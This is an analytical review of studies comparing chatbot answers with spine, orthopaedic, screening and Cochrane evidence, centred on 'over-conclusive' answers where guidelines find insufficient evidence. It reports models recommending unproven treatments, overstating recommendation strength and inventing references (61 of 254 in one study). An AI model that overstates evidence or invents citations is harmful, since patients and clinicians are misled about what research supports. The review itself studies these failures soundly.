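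The overlap between accurate and over-conclusive answers may not have mattered in this first study. GPT-3.5 gave four accurate answers and six over-conclusive ones, and GPT-4 gave 11 and one. For both models, these counts are possible without any answer being in both groups. Duey and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as more likely to give specific recommendations and prone to citing nonexistent sources. They found GPT-4 more conservative.

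The new model's fall from six over-conclusive answers to one could be luck, because there were only 12 questions. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally prone to the error. Later studies found much smaller improvements.

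### A stricter rule for slipped vertebrae

In degenerative spondylolisthesis, wear in the spine lets one vertebra slip forward over the one below. In *ChatGPT versus NASS clinical guidelines for degenerative spondylolisthesis*, Ahmed, Saturno and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the guideline's 28 questions. They applied a stricter rule, counting an answer as concordant only if it accurately reproduced all the major points of the NASS recommendation. The reviewers labelled every other answer either "insufficient" or "over-conclusive", so an over-conclusive answer could no longer also count as correct.

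Ahmed and colleagues also separated questions on which NASS gave a clear recommendation from those on which it did not, which makes their study more useful than most.

| Questions | GPT-3.5 concordant | GPT-4 concordant |
|---|---|---|
| Clear recommendation (9) | 6 (67%) | 6 (67%) |
| No clear recommendation (19) | 7 (37%) | 13 (68%) |
| All (28) | 13 (46%) | 19 (68%) |

GPT-4's whole advantage came from the questions without a clear recommendation. The gain from seven to 13 was not statistically significant (P = 0.104). That P value matches a chi-squared test with a small-sample correction, and without the correction the same counts give about 0.05. The P value does not show that GPT-4 was no better.

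Of GPT-3.5's 15 nonconcordant answers, the reviewers judged 12 over-conclusive and three insufficient. The table shows that 12 of the 15 concerned questions without a clear recommendation and three concerned the others. Because these counts match, the over-conclusive answers were probably all to questions without a clear recommendation, and the insufficient ones all to the others. If so, GPT-3.5 was over-conclusive on 12 of the 19 questions where that error was possible, or 63%. This is an inference from totals, though, and Ahmed and colleagues also mention answers that were too general on questions where NASS offered no best practice.

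"No clear recommendation" is also broader than a statement that the evidence is insufficient, because a reviewer could reasonably include weak advice such as "may be considered".

### The surgeon prompt and low back pain

Shrestha and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 82 questions from the NASS guideline on low back pain. They found that 44% of ChatGPT's answers wrongly implied that the evidence was sufficient. The share fell to 25% when they told the model to answer as a spine surgeon would.

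The same prompt lowered accuracy on questions for which NASS had found no adequate study, from 49% without the surgeon role to 16% with it. This seems contradictory, because the prompt also made models overstate the evidence less often, but the two measures may capture separate errors. Answers given in the surgeon role may more readily acknowledge that the evidence is thin and still recommend what a surgeon would do. They would no longer imply that the evidence is sufficient, but they would still give advice on a question that NASS left open. The figures are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

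ChatGPT also helped grade its own answers in this study, which raises the same concern as GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts in the USPSTF test. The difference in rates between the two prompts is probably more reliable than either rate alone.

### Two teams and one guideline on herniated discs

A herniated disc in the lower back can press on a nerve and send pain down the leg, a condition called lumbar disc herniation with radiculopathy. NASS published a guideline on it in 2012, and two teams compared answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with that guideline. *Use of ChatGPT for Determining Clinical and Surgical Treatment of Lumbar Disc Herniation With Radiculopathy* (Restrepo Mejia, Arroyave and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 29 items. *Lumbar disc herniation with radiculopathy* (Kayastha, Lakshmanan and colleagues, 2024) started with 29 questions and kept 15, mainly dropping those about costs and patients'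 functional outcomes and some that were highly specific.

Both teams used the four codes from the blood-clot study.

| Code | Restrepo Mejia and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Restrepo Mejia and colleagues, GPT-4 | Kayastha and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Kayastha and colleagues, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 of 29 (52%) | 17 of 29 (59%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Over-conclusive | 14 of 29 (48%) | 13 of 29 (45%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
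| Supplementary | 24 of 29 (83%) | 27 of 29 (93%) | 15 of 15 (100%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Incomplete | 11 of 29 (38%) | 8 of 29 (28%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |

Both teams found GPT-3.5 over-conclusive in just under half of its answers and GPT-4 only a little better. Neither found anything like the drop from 50% to 8% in the blood clot study, so that improvement probably depended heavily on the study's particular 12 questions.

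The two teams reached opposite conclusions about supplementary information. Kayastha and colleagues found that GPT-4 added less of it than GPT-3.5, the only statistically significant difference between the models in their study (p = 0.014). Restrepo Mejia and colleagues found that GPT-4 added more. The teams used different sets of questions, and ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time, which could explain part of the disagreement. They may also have differed on how much extra material counts as supplementary. Coders make a similar judgment about over-conclusive answers when they decide whether "exercise is often helpful" is a recommendation.

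The teams also defined the over-conclusive code differently. Restrepo Mejia and colleagues applied it to recommendations "not mentioned in the NASS guidelines". Read literally, this definition includes advice about a treatment the panel never considered. Kayastha and colleagues applied the code only to topics where NASS had found too little evidence to make a recommendation.

In both studies, some answers were both accurate and over-conclusive. Restrepo Mejia and colleagues counted 17 accurate and 13 over-conclusive answers among GPT-4's 29, so at least one was both. Kayastha and colleagues publish their codes for each question, and they coded both models' answers to two of the 15 questions as accurate and over-conclusive.

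Their written rule seems to forbid coding over-conclusive answers as accurate, since it defines an answer as inaccurate if it "provided a definitive recommendation despite insufficient evidence". They explain that they coded accuracy for the answer as a whole and applied the other codes to its parts. That is sensible for a broad question such as the role of drug treatment, where a model could be right about most drugs and too conclusive about one. But it means that coders marked some answers with the same fault as inaccurate and others as accurate, depending on how they weighed the rest of the text.

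### What ChatGPT recommended

Kayastha and colleagues describe several of the answers in enough detail to compare them with the guideline. The table uses their account of what NASS concluded.

| Topic | NASS position | ChatGPT's answer | Codes for both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination findings | Recommends muscle and sensory testing and raising the straight leg; insufficient evidence on reflexes and range of motion | Also mentioned reflexes and range of motion as possible signs | Accurate, over-conclusive |
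| Drugs | Some form of insufficient evidence | Recommended anti-inflammatory drugs, muscle relaxants and oral steroids | Accurate, over-conclusive |
| Physical therapy and exercise | Some form of insufficient evidence, with the work group's opinion in favour of exercise | Called them essential | Inaccurate, over-conclusive |
| Route for steroid injections near the spine | Does not support one route as superior | Claimed that the routes differ in risk and effectiveness | Inaccurate, over-conclusive |
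| Timing of surgery | Earlier surgery, within a year, gives better results | Said that no single time is best for everyone | Inaccurate, not over-conclusive |

The answer about drugs is the clearest over-conclusive case. Anti-inflammatory drugs and muscle relaxants are common treatments for back pain, and doctors' recommendations of them will appear many times in the medical writing used to train a model. ChatGPT presented common practice as though the evidence supported it. Avnat and colleagues later found a similar tendency in preventive care.

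The error in the answer about injections was subtler. One study found that a particular route gave more patients complete or partial relief, but NASS considered the study and did not conclude that the route was better. An answer that repeats the finding is accurate about the study but omits the panel's judgement that one study is not enough. The constructed "advice against" answer on vitamin D has the same flaw.

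Exercise is harder to classify. The NASS work group favoured it, as an opinion and not as a graded recommendation, so a patient who followed ChatGPT's advice would have done roughly what the work group thought best. But "essential" was too strong a word, and the answer should have said that the advice rested on opinion. The two reviewers disagreed about a code only on this topic, and a third reviewer decided the code.

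ChatGPT made the opposite mistake on the timing of surgery, hedging where NASS was definite. A study that counted only over-conclusive answers would miss this error.

The codes in Kayastha and colleagues' table don't always match their text. They say they coded the answers about examination findings as accurate because neither model made definitive claims, but the table also codes those answers as over-conclusive. They list the drug advice among ChatGPT's "incorrect and definitive claims", but the table codes the drug answers as accurate. These two questions make up 13% of the test. Removing the over-conclusive code from the examination answers alone would lower the rate of over-conclusive answers from 47% to 40% for GPT-3.5 and from 33% to 27% for GPT-4.

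The researchers' preparation of the answers may have raised the count of over-conclusive ones. Before grading, they removed transitional phrases, repetition and "unnecessary verbiage". This could have removed some hedges too, since "it is worth noting that research is limited" can look like filler. They also gave no credit when ChatGPT added a caveat and suggested seeing a healthcare provider, because they judged that this had no use in clinical scenarios. That decision is defensible for referrals, but a caveat sometimes tells the reader that evidence is lacking.

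The two reviewers agreed very closely (kappa 0.966), and this kappa compares two people, unlike the one in the USPSTF test. However, both reviewers helped write the study, and only one of its six authors lists a medical degree, so at least one reviewer was not a qualified doctor.

The reported rate also depends on which questions are counted. A model can be over-conclusive only where the guideline leaves something open, so a question such as "what is the best definition of this condition?" gives it little opportunity. Kayastha and colleagues say that all eight questions on nonsurgical treatment involved some form of insufficient evidence. GPT-3.5 was over-conclusive on five of those eight (63%) and GPT-4 on four (50%), compared with 47% and 33% for all 15 questions.

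### A second kind of slipped vertebra

*A comparative analysis between ChatGPT versus NASS clinical guidelines for adult isthmic spondylolisthesis* (Lin, Krzyż and colleagues, 2025) tested the same two models on a related condition, in which a vertebra slips because of a defect in the bone. On the 31 questions in the 2014 NASS guideline, GPT-3.5 agreed with the guideline 45% of the time and the newer GPT-4 42%.

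GPT-3.5 was right on 91% of questions with definitive recommendations, but both models were right on only 20% of questions with no direct recommendation. These percentages are consistent with 11 questions of the first type and 20 of the second. If so, GPT-3.5 would have been right on ten of the 11 and GPT-4 on nine, and each would have been right on four of the 20.

This is the clearest evidence among the older studies that ChatGPT had learned what NASS recommended but still failed to say so when NASS made no recommendation. It also conflicts with Ahmed and colleagues' results. On questions without a clear recommendation, GPT-4 was concordant in 13 of 19 cases (68%) for degenerative spondylolisthesis and four of 20 (20%) for isthmic spondylolisthesis. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

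The conditions are similar and both guidelines come from NASS, so ChatGPT probably didn't have far more information about one than about the other. The two teams may have judged the answers by different standards. If GPT-4 wrote that evidence for a treatment was limited and that some patients might benefit from it, a lenient reviewer would call this concordant with an insufficient-evidence statement, and a strict one would object to the mention of benefit. The teams may also have tested different versions of GPT-4, since OpenAI updated it more than once under the same name.

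Summaries of this literature can understate the problem. The scoping review *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Low Back Pain* describes both models in Lin's study as "broadly concordant with guidelines", with more variance where the guidelines lacked evidence. This description is generous, because the models disagreed with the guideline on more than half of the questions.

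### When the best evidence did worst

*Can generative artificial intelligence provide accurate medical advice?* (Saturno, Restrepo Mejia and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 did better where evidence was weak than where it was strong, the reverse of what the studies discussed so far seem to show. The study compared GPT-4's answers with guidelines from the Congress of Neurological Surgeons on acute injuries to the cervical spine and spinal cord. The researchers wrote 36 questions and noted whether each recommendation drew on level I evidence, the highest quality, or only on level II and III evidence.

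GPT-4's answers matched 22 of the 36 recommendations. They matched 80.8% of those with only level II or III evidence, which must be 21 of 26, so they matched one of the ten with level I evidence.

This does not show that GPT-4 handled insufficient evidence well. Level III evidence is weak, but a panel had still turned it into advice, so the test concerned the quality of evidence, not the absence of a recommendation. Advice based on weak evidence is often mild ("may be considered"), and a model that hedges will match it easily, as with the Task Force's C grade. A general answer will miss the more specific advice that is likelier when evidence is strong. The reviewers sorted the failures into "insufficient" and "contradictory" answers and had no code for over-conclusive ones.

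The type of question may also explain some of the difference. GPT-4 matched 17 of 24 recommendations on treatment but only one of five on clinical assessment, and some of the level I recommendations may have been about assessment. But question type can't explain all of it, because GPT-4 failed on nine level I recommendations and only four assessment questions, so at least five of the level I failures were about diagnosis or treatment.

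The crucial group contains only ten recommendations, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it. It still counts against the idea that a model's accuracy rises with the quality of the evidence. How a panel uses the evidence and how specific its wording is probably matter more.

Other spine comparisons cannot detect over-conclusive answers, because their questions call for a yes or a no. *Evaluating the Adherence of Large Language Models to Surgical Guidelines* gave four chatbots ten short patient cases and asked whether NASS criteria for insurance coverage supported fusing vertebrae in the neck. The criteria supported surgery in seven cases, so a chatbot that always said yes would have agreed with NASS in seven of the ten. ChatGPT with GPT-4 and Bing Chat agreed in six, and ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and Google Bard agreed in five.

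*Evaluation of GPT-4 concordance with north American spine society guidelines for lumbar fusion surgery* used a similar design for the lower back. It reports better agreement than Ahmed and colleagues or Restrepo Mejia and colleagues did, and lists its binary scoring as one difference between the studies. Under binary scoring, the official answer to every case is yes or no, so the correct response is never that the evidence is insufficient.

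### Small samples from one research group

The individual rates are very uncertain. Kayastha's rate of seven over-conclusive answers in 15 has a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 70%, and Restrepo Mejia's rate of 14 in 29 has one of about 31% to 66%. Duey and colleagues found a single over-conclusive answer for GPT-4, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 35%. These intervals account only for the small number of questions, not for any disagreement about the coding.

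The studies are also not fully independent. Those on blood clots, degenerative spondylolisthesis, disc herniation (the 29-item version) and neck injuries all come from a group at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. *An analysis of ChatGPT recommendations for the diagnosis and treatment of cervical radiculopathy* (Hoang, Liou and colleagues, 2024), a comparison on pinched nerves in the neck, comes from the same group. Zaidat, Ahmed and Cho are authors of all five papers, and Shrestha, who led the low back pain study, is an author of three.

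One group ran several of these studies but changed its coding rule from paper to paper, which makes them harder to compare than if they had shared a method. If the group's members share a view of what counts as a recommendation, that view will still affect all of their rates in the same direction. Kayastha and colleagues work elsewhere, but they took the four codes from Duey and colleagues and adapted their question categories from another study by members of the same group. Lin's team in Taiwan provides a more independent check, and it found GPT-4 much less reliable on questions without a recommendation than Ahmed and colleagues had.

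### Old guidelines and newer models

A statement that evidence is insufficient describes the research available when it was written. The guidelines behind most of these studies date from 2009 to 2014, while the models were trained on material from up to 2022 or 2023. If a good trial had supported a treatment in 2018, an answer recommending it might have reflected the evidence better than the guideline did, but the coders would still have called the answer over-conclusive. Kayastha and colleagues acknowledge the gap in dates as a limitation. None of the studies seems to have checked how many over-conclusive answers were supported by newer evidence.

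*Assessing the clinical support capabilities of ChatGPT 4o and ChatGPT 4o mini* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and two more. The people who coded the earlier answers may not have been specialists, and they knew a machine had written the answers, which could have biased their coding. Wang and colleagues gave 21 questions from the 2012 disc herniation guideline to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. Five orthopaedic surgeons scored the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy without knowing their source. GPT-4o averaged 4.65 and GPT-4o mini 4.63.

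These are excellent scores, and Wang and colleagues mention "the possibility of even replacing doctors in the future". But the scale has no category for a recommendation that the evidence doesn't support. A surgeon who prescribes anti-inflammatory drugs every week may well give full marks to an answer that recommends them, although earlier coders would have called it over-conclusive. The blinding was an improvement, but the question also changed from whether the answer reflects the guideline to whether it sounds right to a surgeon.

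The surgeons' reliability scores resemble the older results in one respect. These scores, out of 7, were based on how much of the information could be confirmed in medical sources. Both models scored 7 on the definition and history of the condition, and lowest on nonsurgical treatment, at 6.16 and 6.04. Kayastha and colleagues found insufficient evidence behind every NASS answer on nonsurgical treatment.

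*The double-edged sword of generative AI* (2025) extended the NASS comparisons to Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The researchers asked 33 guideline questions and scored the answers for alignment with NASS on a five-point scale. The overall score was 3.5, which they considered acceptable. The models cited no sources later than 2023, so they were probably not new when the study came out.

The researchers also checked all 254 references that the two models supplied and found that 61 (24%) did not exist. Invented references are especially misleading where a guideline panel searched for studies and found none, because they appear to supply the missing evidence. Even the real references were often not the ones the guideline panels had used. Of the peer-reviewed papers that each model cited, 27 of Claude's 111 and one of Gemini's 36 also appear in the NASS guidelines.

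Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on more recent models in *Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-5*. In August 2025, they tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1 on two NASS guidelines from September 2024, which cover vertebrae that have collapsed because of osteoporosis or cancer. Using such recent guidelines largely avoids the problem of outdated statements.

Chen and colleagues turned each of 87 recommendations into a closed question and also asked 34 broader open questions. Four spine surgeons with 22 to 31 years of experience scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. Of the closed questions, 41 came from insufficient-evidence statements (grade I), more than twice as many as either study of slipped vertebrae had.

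| Average score, closed questions | Grades A to C | Grade I |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.51 | 3.80 |
| Consistency across three attempts | 4.02 | 3.80 |
| Freedom from made-up or distorted content | 4.54 | 4.09 |
| Self-awareness | 3.82 | 3.99 |

On this scale 4 means accurate and 3 means neutral, so the models were mostly accurate on grade I statements, but clearly less so than on the rest. For 20 closed questions, at least one answer averaged below 3 on some measure. These included 13 of the 41 grade I questions (32%) and seven of the 46 others (15%).

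Grade I answers did better only on self-awareness. The surgeons gave high scores for acknowledging a specific limit in the model's knowledge or in the evidence, not for general hedging. This is close to the distinction between reporting an evidence gap and equivocating, which the USPSTF test handled poorly. Chen and colleagues see the result as a sign that models have learned some restraint where evidence is lacking. However, the difference was only 0.17 points, and the median was 4 in both groups.

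A model can score higher on self-awareness and lower on accuracy if it admits that the evidence is limited and then recommends the treatment anyway. The surgeon prompt in the low back pain study may have had the same effect. Chen and colleagues report that the models sometimes turned insufficient-evidence statements into "overly definitive claims", but they did not count over-conclusive answers because they replaced the old codes with scales. No one seems to have applied the original code to GPT-5 or any later model, so it is unknown how far the rates of 33% to 48% for disc herniation have fallen.

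Chen and colleagues' set-up may have made the test easier in some ways and harder in others. In every prompt, they told the model to imagine being an experienced spine surgeon and to answer from evidence-based research, which few patients would do. The closed questions kept the substance of each recommendation, and any question that also kept a phrase like "insufficient evidence" would have given the answer away. They also left out 17 clinical questions for which NASS had found no adequate study. ChatGPT's accuracy in its surgeon role had fallen to 16% on questions of this kind. But they switched off web search, so neither model could look up the guideline and see that NASS had made no recommendation.

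## Other specialty guidelines and cancer screening

Outside spine surgery, few researchers have used a code for over-conclusive answers. *The assessment of ChatGPT‐4's performance compared to expert's consensus* used one for chronic ankle instability, but it compared ChatGPT with the views of foot and ankle experts. On multiple-choice questions, an answer counted as right if it matched the experts' most frequent choice. Experts can have a most frequent choice even when nobody has run a trial, so matching it shows little about what a model does when evidence is missing.

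Most studies in other specialties measure only whether the model agreed with the guideline. Few report results for insufficient-evidence statements separately, so most don't show how models handle those statements.

### Five open questions on shoulder arthritis

*Evaluating the perspectives of ChatGPT and Gemini on glenohumeral osteoarthritis management* (Megafu, Guerrero and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4's and Gemini's answers about 20 treatments with the AAOS guideline on arthritis of the shoulder joint. Two reviewers coded each answer as concordant or not.

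The AAOS work group wrote that it lacked reliable evidence to recommend for or against five of the treatments: acupuncture, dry needling, cupping, glucosamine with chondroitin, and TENS, which passes a mild electric current through the skin.

| AAOS position | ChatGPT-4 concordant | Gemini concordant |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended (10) | 10 | 5 |
| Advised against (5) | 4 | 5 |
| No recommendation (5) | 5 | 2 |

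The paper doesn't define concordance for a treatment when the guideline makes no recommendation for or against it. It also prints only the answers that failed, so readers have to infer the rule from Gemini's three failures. Gemini wrote that acupuncture "is not definitively recommended", that glucosamine and chondroitin "are not recommended", and that TENS "is not recommended". The reviewers evidently read all three as advice against the treatment.

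That is fair for glucosamine but harsh for acupuncture. Megafu and colleagues asked "Is acupuncture recommended for the treatment of glenohumeral osteoarthritis?", and the literal answer is no, because the AAOS does not recommend it. In ordinary English, "not recommended" can mean either that a panel advised against something or that it gave no advice.

The paper prints none of ChatGPT's five concordant answers on these treatments, only its one failure, which was about injections of hyaluronic acid, a joint lubricant. ChatGPT wrote that these are "sometimes recommended", can relieve pain, and work better for some people than for others, although the AAOS had found strong evidence of no benefit. If ChatGPT described acupuncture in the same way, the reviewers may well have passed the answer, because hedging looks neutral. The 100% score therefore shows that the reviewers thought ChatGPT avoided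 taking sides on the five treatments, but not that it told the user the evidence was missing.

Advice against a treatment also differs very little from no advice in this guideline. The work group wrote that stem cell injections "cannot be recommended" in the absence of reliable evidence, and Megafu and colleagues listed them as advised against. An answer such as "not recommended, because good studies are lacking" would be concordant for stem cells but probably not for acupuncture, although the evidence is much the same for both.

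Gemini gave negative or lukewarm answers about at least 13 of the 20 treatments, which helps explain its perfect score on the five that the AAOS advised against. Three of its five failures on recommended treatments came from a single guideline sentence that lets surgeons choose among three ways of getting past a tendon at the front of the shoulder. Megafu and colleagues asked about each technique separately. Gemini answered that one of them "is not necessarily recommended", which is compatible with that choice, but the reviewers marked it as a failure.

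The most relevant group has only five treatments, so the difference between five concordant answers and two could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.17). The direction of Gemini's errors is more informative. In the spine studies, ChatGPT tended to recommend treatments that the panel had left open, whereas Gemini told users that such treatments were not recommended.

Grouping the statements by the AAOS's own labels would have hidden this. The guideline labels a statement "consensus" when it rests on expert opinion because evidence is missing or conflicting. Twelve of the 20 statements have that label: four recommendations, three pieces of advice against a treatment, and the five statements that take no position.

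### Comparisons that pool weak and strong statements

Several other studies have compared models with AAOS guidance. Nwachukwu, Varady and colleagues (2025), in *Do Currently Available Large Language Models Provide Musculoskeletal Treatment Recommendations*, tested four models on injuries to the anterior cruciate ligament (ACL) of the knee and on tears of the rotator cuff, the tendons that steady the shoulder. Caruso, Ohlsen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Recommendations for Rotator Cuff Injuries*, covered only the rotator cuff and used only statements of strong or moderate strength. *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations*, on ligament and meniscus injuries, also used only strong or moderate statements.

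*Deep research capabilities in GPT-5 thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2026) tested newer models that could search the web. *Can Artificial Intelligence Align with Evidence?* (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o on questions about knee replacement. An earlier comparison covered hip and knee osteoarthritis.

| Guidance | Models | Questions | Concordance | Separate result for limited or inconclusive statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
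| Hip and knee osteoarthritis | ChatGPT, Google's Bard | 20 | 80%, 60% | Not in the abstract |
| Rotator cuff and ACL (Nwachukwu and colleagues) | ChatGPT-4, Gemini, Claude 3, Mistral-7B | 48 | 58% to 79% | Not in the abstract |
| Rotator cuff (Caruso and colleagues) | ChatGPT, Gemini | 21 | 57%, 67% | No, weaker statements left out |
| Rotator cuff and ACL (*Deep research capabilities in GPT-5 thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro*) | GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each with and without Deep Research | 46 | 98% to 100% | Not in the abstract |
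| Knee replacement (*Can Artificial Intelligence Align with Evidence?*) | ChatGPT-4o | 20 | 60% | Not in the abstract |

In the hip and knee comparison, ChatGPT encouraged "non-recommended" treatments in 30% of queries and Bard in 60%. The term could cover both treatments that the AAOS advises against and treatments on which it takes no position, so it is unclear whether these results fit the over-conclusive pattern.

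The two rotator cuff studies that coded neutral answers found many. Nwachukwu and colleagues classed 22.4% of 192 answers as "indeterminate", meaning neutral with no definite recommendation, and only 7.3% as discordant. They counted the indeterminate answers as failing to match the guideline. This is right only where the AAOS gave advice, and the abstract doesn't report how many of the 48 statements gave no advice.

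Caruso and colleagues avoided that ambiguity by testing only statements in which the AAOS took a position based on good evidence, so neutral answers were clearly failures. ChatGPT was neutral on seven of the 21 statements and Gemini on five, and each contradicted the guideline on two. A model that is neutral on a third of well-supported treatments will also sometimes match an insufficient-evidence statement by accident.

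*Can Artificial Intelligence Align with Evidence?* used a better set of codes, which distinguish a weak recommendation from an open question. Its reviewers sorted ChatGPT-4o's answers into "should do", "could do", "do not do" and "uncertain", following the guideline's framework. However, the abstract gives only the overall 60%.

The newest models did far better. Two surgeons judged 182 of 184 answers from four configurations of GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro to be concordant. The study asked 31 questions about the AAOS rotator cuff guidance, in which Caruso and colleagues found 21 treatment recommendations of strong or moderate strength. Some of the questions, probably up to ten, must therefore have come from limited or consensus statements.

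This is the best sign so far that current models can handle limited evidence in orthopaedics, but it isn't conclusive, because the models could search the web and may have found the guideline. The abstract also mentions no separate code for neutral answers, and it is unclear whether any of the 46 statements gave no recommendation.

Scoring can also hide the omission of a caveat. In another comparison with AAOS recommendations, two surgeons rated ChatGPT and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, on a scale from 0 to 4. They judged 84.8% of ChatGPT's answers and 75.8% of NotebookLM's fully concordant, and results varied more where evidence was limited. Answers that left out qualifiers about the evidence scored 3, for partial concordance. Deducting one point understates the error when the guideline's whole message is that the evidence is insufficient.

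### Strength ratings for hip fractures

Only one of the AAOS comparisons lets readers count "limited" statements, which give weak advice, separately. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Discrepancies in ChatGPT’s Hip Fracture Recommendations in Older Adults*, turned 19 statements from the 2021 guideline into questions. They asked GPT-4o to label each one as strong, moderate, limited or consensus, and repeated the test three times at 24-hour intervals.

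They report accuracy of 68.4%, 57.9% and 63.2% in the three runs. Their table of individual answers gives a less flattering picture.

| AAOS label | Statements | Correct labels over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 11 | 31 of 33 |
| Moderate | 5 | 4 of 15 |
| Limited | 3 | 1 of 9 |

A model that answered "strong" every time would have scored 57.9%, exactly what GPT-4o scored in its second run.

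GPT-4o labelled the limited statements "strong" four times, "consensus" four times and "limited" once, so it both overstated and understated their strength. The clearest overstatement was about walking after surgery. Based on low-quality evidence, the AAOS says patients "may" be considered for immediate full weight bearing. GPT-4o called the recommendation strong in all three runs and rated the evidence high quality in two of them.

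Putting full weight on the leg soon after surgery is common practice, which may be why GPT-4o rated the advice so highly. The AAOS gave advice in all 19 statements, including this one, so GPT-4o's error was that it overstated how strong the advice was.

### Breast screening from age 75

Cancer screening offers a more direct test, because the USPSTF grades it differently for different ages. For *Are AI chatbots concordant with evidence-based cancer screening recommendations?* (2025), Nickel, Ayre and colleagues gave ChatGPT seven prompts about the benefits and harms of breast and prostate screening. They used GPT-3.5, then the free version, in March 2024. Cancer screening specialists scored the answers on 60 criteria, such as whether ChatGPT correctly described false positives or overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm).

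For each criterion, the experts gave 2 points for full concordance, 1 for partial concordance and 0 if the information was missing or wrong. They took off a point for invented or irrelevant content. ChatGPT's answers were fully concordant on 43 criteria (71.7%), partly concordant on three and not concordant on 14.

Only one of the seven prompts fell under an I statement. In its 2016 recommendation, which Nickel and colleagues used to judge the answers, the Task Force found insufficient evidence on mammography for women aged 75 and over. ChatGPT did much worse on this prompt than on any other.

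| Criterion for breast screening | Score at age 60 | Score at age 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths from breast cancer | 2 | 0 |
| Fewer advanced cancers | 2 | 0 |
| False positives | 2 | 0 |
| Biopsies | 1 | 0 |
| False negatives | 0 | 2 |
| Overdiagnosis | 2 | 0 |
| Overtreatment | 2 | 0 |

For a woman of 75, ChatGPT covered all seven subjects, so the zeros reflect incorrect content, not omissions. Nickel and colleagues report that the content it invented for this age group mainly extrapolated benefits. ChatGPT apparently told a 75-year-old that screening would give her the benefits that trials had shown it could give younger women. This resembles the over-conclusive pattern in spine care, though the experts scored individual claims, not whether ChatGPT advised her to have the test.

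The zeros for harms are harder to interpret. A 75-year-old can have false positives, and the paper doesn't explain what was wrong with ChatGPT's description of them. The experts may have given zeros because the Task Force had not established how often these harms occur at that age, but that seems inconsistent with giving full marks for false negatives.

Nickel and colleagues point out that nine of the 14 non-concordant criteria came from the oldest age groups. Age alone doesn't explain this, because ChatGPT was fully concordant on seven of ten prostate criteria at both 60 and 70. The Task Force had a clear answer for men from age 70, giving prostate screening a D grade, which means it recommends against it. ChatGPT did much worse for older women than for younger women, and the Task Force had no clear answer for the older group. This pattern is only suggestive, since each group was tested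 with one prompt.

The study never scored whether ChatGPT said that the evidence was insufficient for a woman of 75, which was the most important point at that age. The breast criterion about recommendations and informed decisions applied only to the prompt for a 45-year-old. No criterion covered extra scans for women with dense breasts, on which the Task Force also had an I statement. The overall 71.7% mostly reflects questions that the panel had answered, and it rises to 79% (42 of 53) without the prompt for age 75.

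### "No evidence" as one of three answers

Wang and Chen (2026) report the largest set of separate results, in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*. They built more than 20,000 questions from heart guidelines, documents of the kind US insurers publish for clinicians, and reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that gathers and assesses studies on medical questions. Models had to answer the questions from the reviews and the insurers' documents with "yes", "no" or "no evidence".

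For 1,054 questions from Cochrane reviews, the correct answer was "no evidence". GPT-4o-mini gave the following answers.

| Answer from GPT-4o-mini | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 622 | 59% |
| No | 251 | 24% |
| No evidence | 181 | 17% |

When the evidence was missing, this model claimed a benefit more than three times as often as it reported the gap. GPT-5 reported the gap about twice as often as this model did, but still in only 37% of cases. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model showed similar patterns across the three answers.

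One of GPT-5's errors closely resembles those in the spine studies. Wang and Chen asked whether surgery to fix the shoulder blade in place improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy. GPT-5 noted that there were no randomised trials and that all the data were observational, but still answered "yes". A user in a conversation would at least have seen that caveat, but the study scored only the choice among three fixed labels, so the 59% is not directly comparable with rates based on full answers.

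The insurers' documents appear to show the opposite. GPT-4o-mini answered "no evidence" to 193 of the 316 questions (61%) for which that was correct. But it gave that answer 3,867 times, to a large share of all the questions, and only 5% of those answers were right. Some questions were too vague to answer, such as whether "an intervention" is acceptable because it does minimal harm. A model's success on insufficient-evidence statements means little without a count of how often it claims a lack of evidence on other questions.

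The answer key has weaknesses too. GPT-4o wrote both the questions and the correct answers, and human reviewers agreed with 85% of the answers they checked. Much of the disagreement came from how one reviewer distinguished "no" from "no evidence", the distinction that matters most here. The key is also inconsistent about it. Wang and Chen describe a comparison of two ways of fixing a shoulder implant, which found no significant difference, as "no evidence", but they list a non-significant result for fluoxetine in seasonal depression as "no".

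A heart guideline described the effectiveness of tranexamic acid for a type of brain haemorrhage as "not well established", but the answer key counted this as support for the drug. A model that answered "no" was marked wrong, although "yes" didn't accurately reflect the guideline either.

These problems make the exact percentages doubtful, but probably not the general finding. A few hundred bad labels can't explain an excess of 622 "yes" answers over 181 correct ones, and the models did much better on questions with a positive answer, of which GPT-5 got 75% right.

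Giving the model sources may help. When GPT-4o-mini received three relevant abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, its overall accuracy on the Cochrane questions rose from 60.3% to 79.9%. The article gives no separate figure for "no evidence" questions. On those, a search could also mislead the model by turning up a single favourable study.

### Endorsement and rejection outside spine care

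Models give over-conclusive answers outside spine care too, most clearly on the Cochrane questions and less directly in the advice to a 75-year-old about mammograms. But they also err in the opposite direction, as Gemini did on shoulder arthritis and GPT-4o-mini did on a quarter of the Cochrane questions without evidence.

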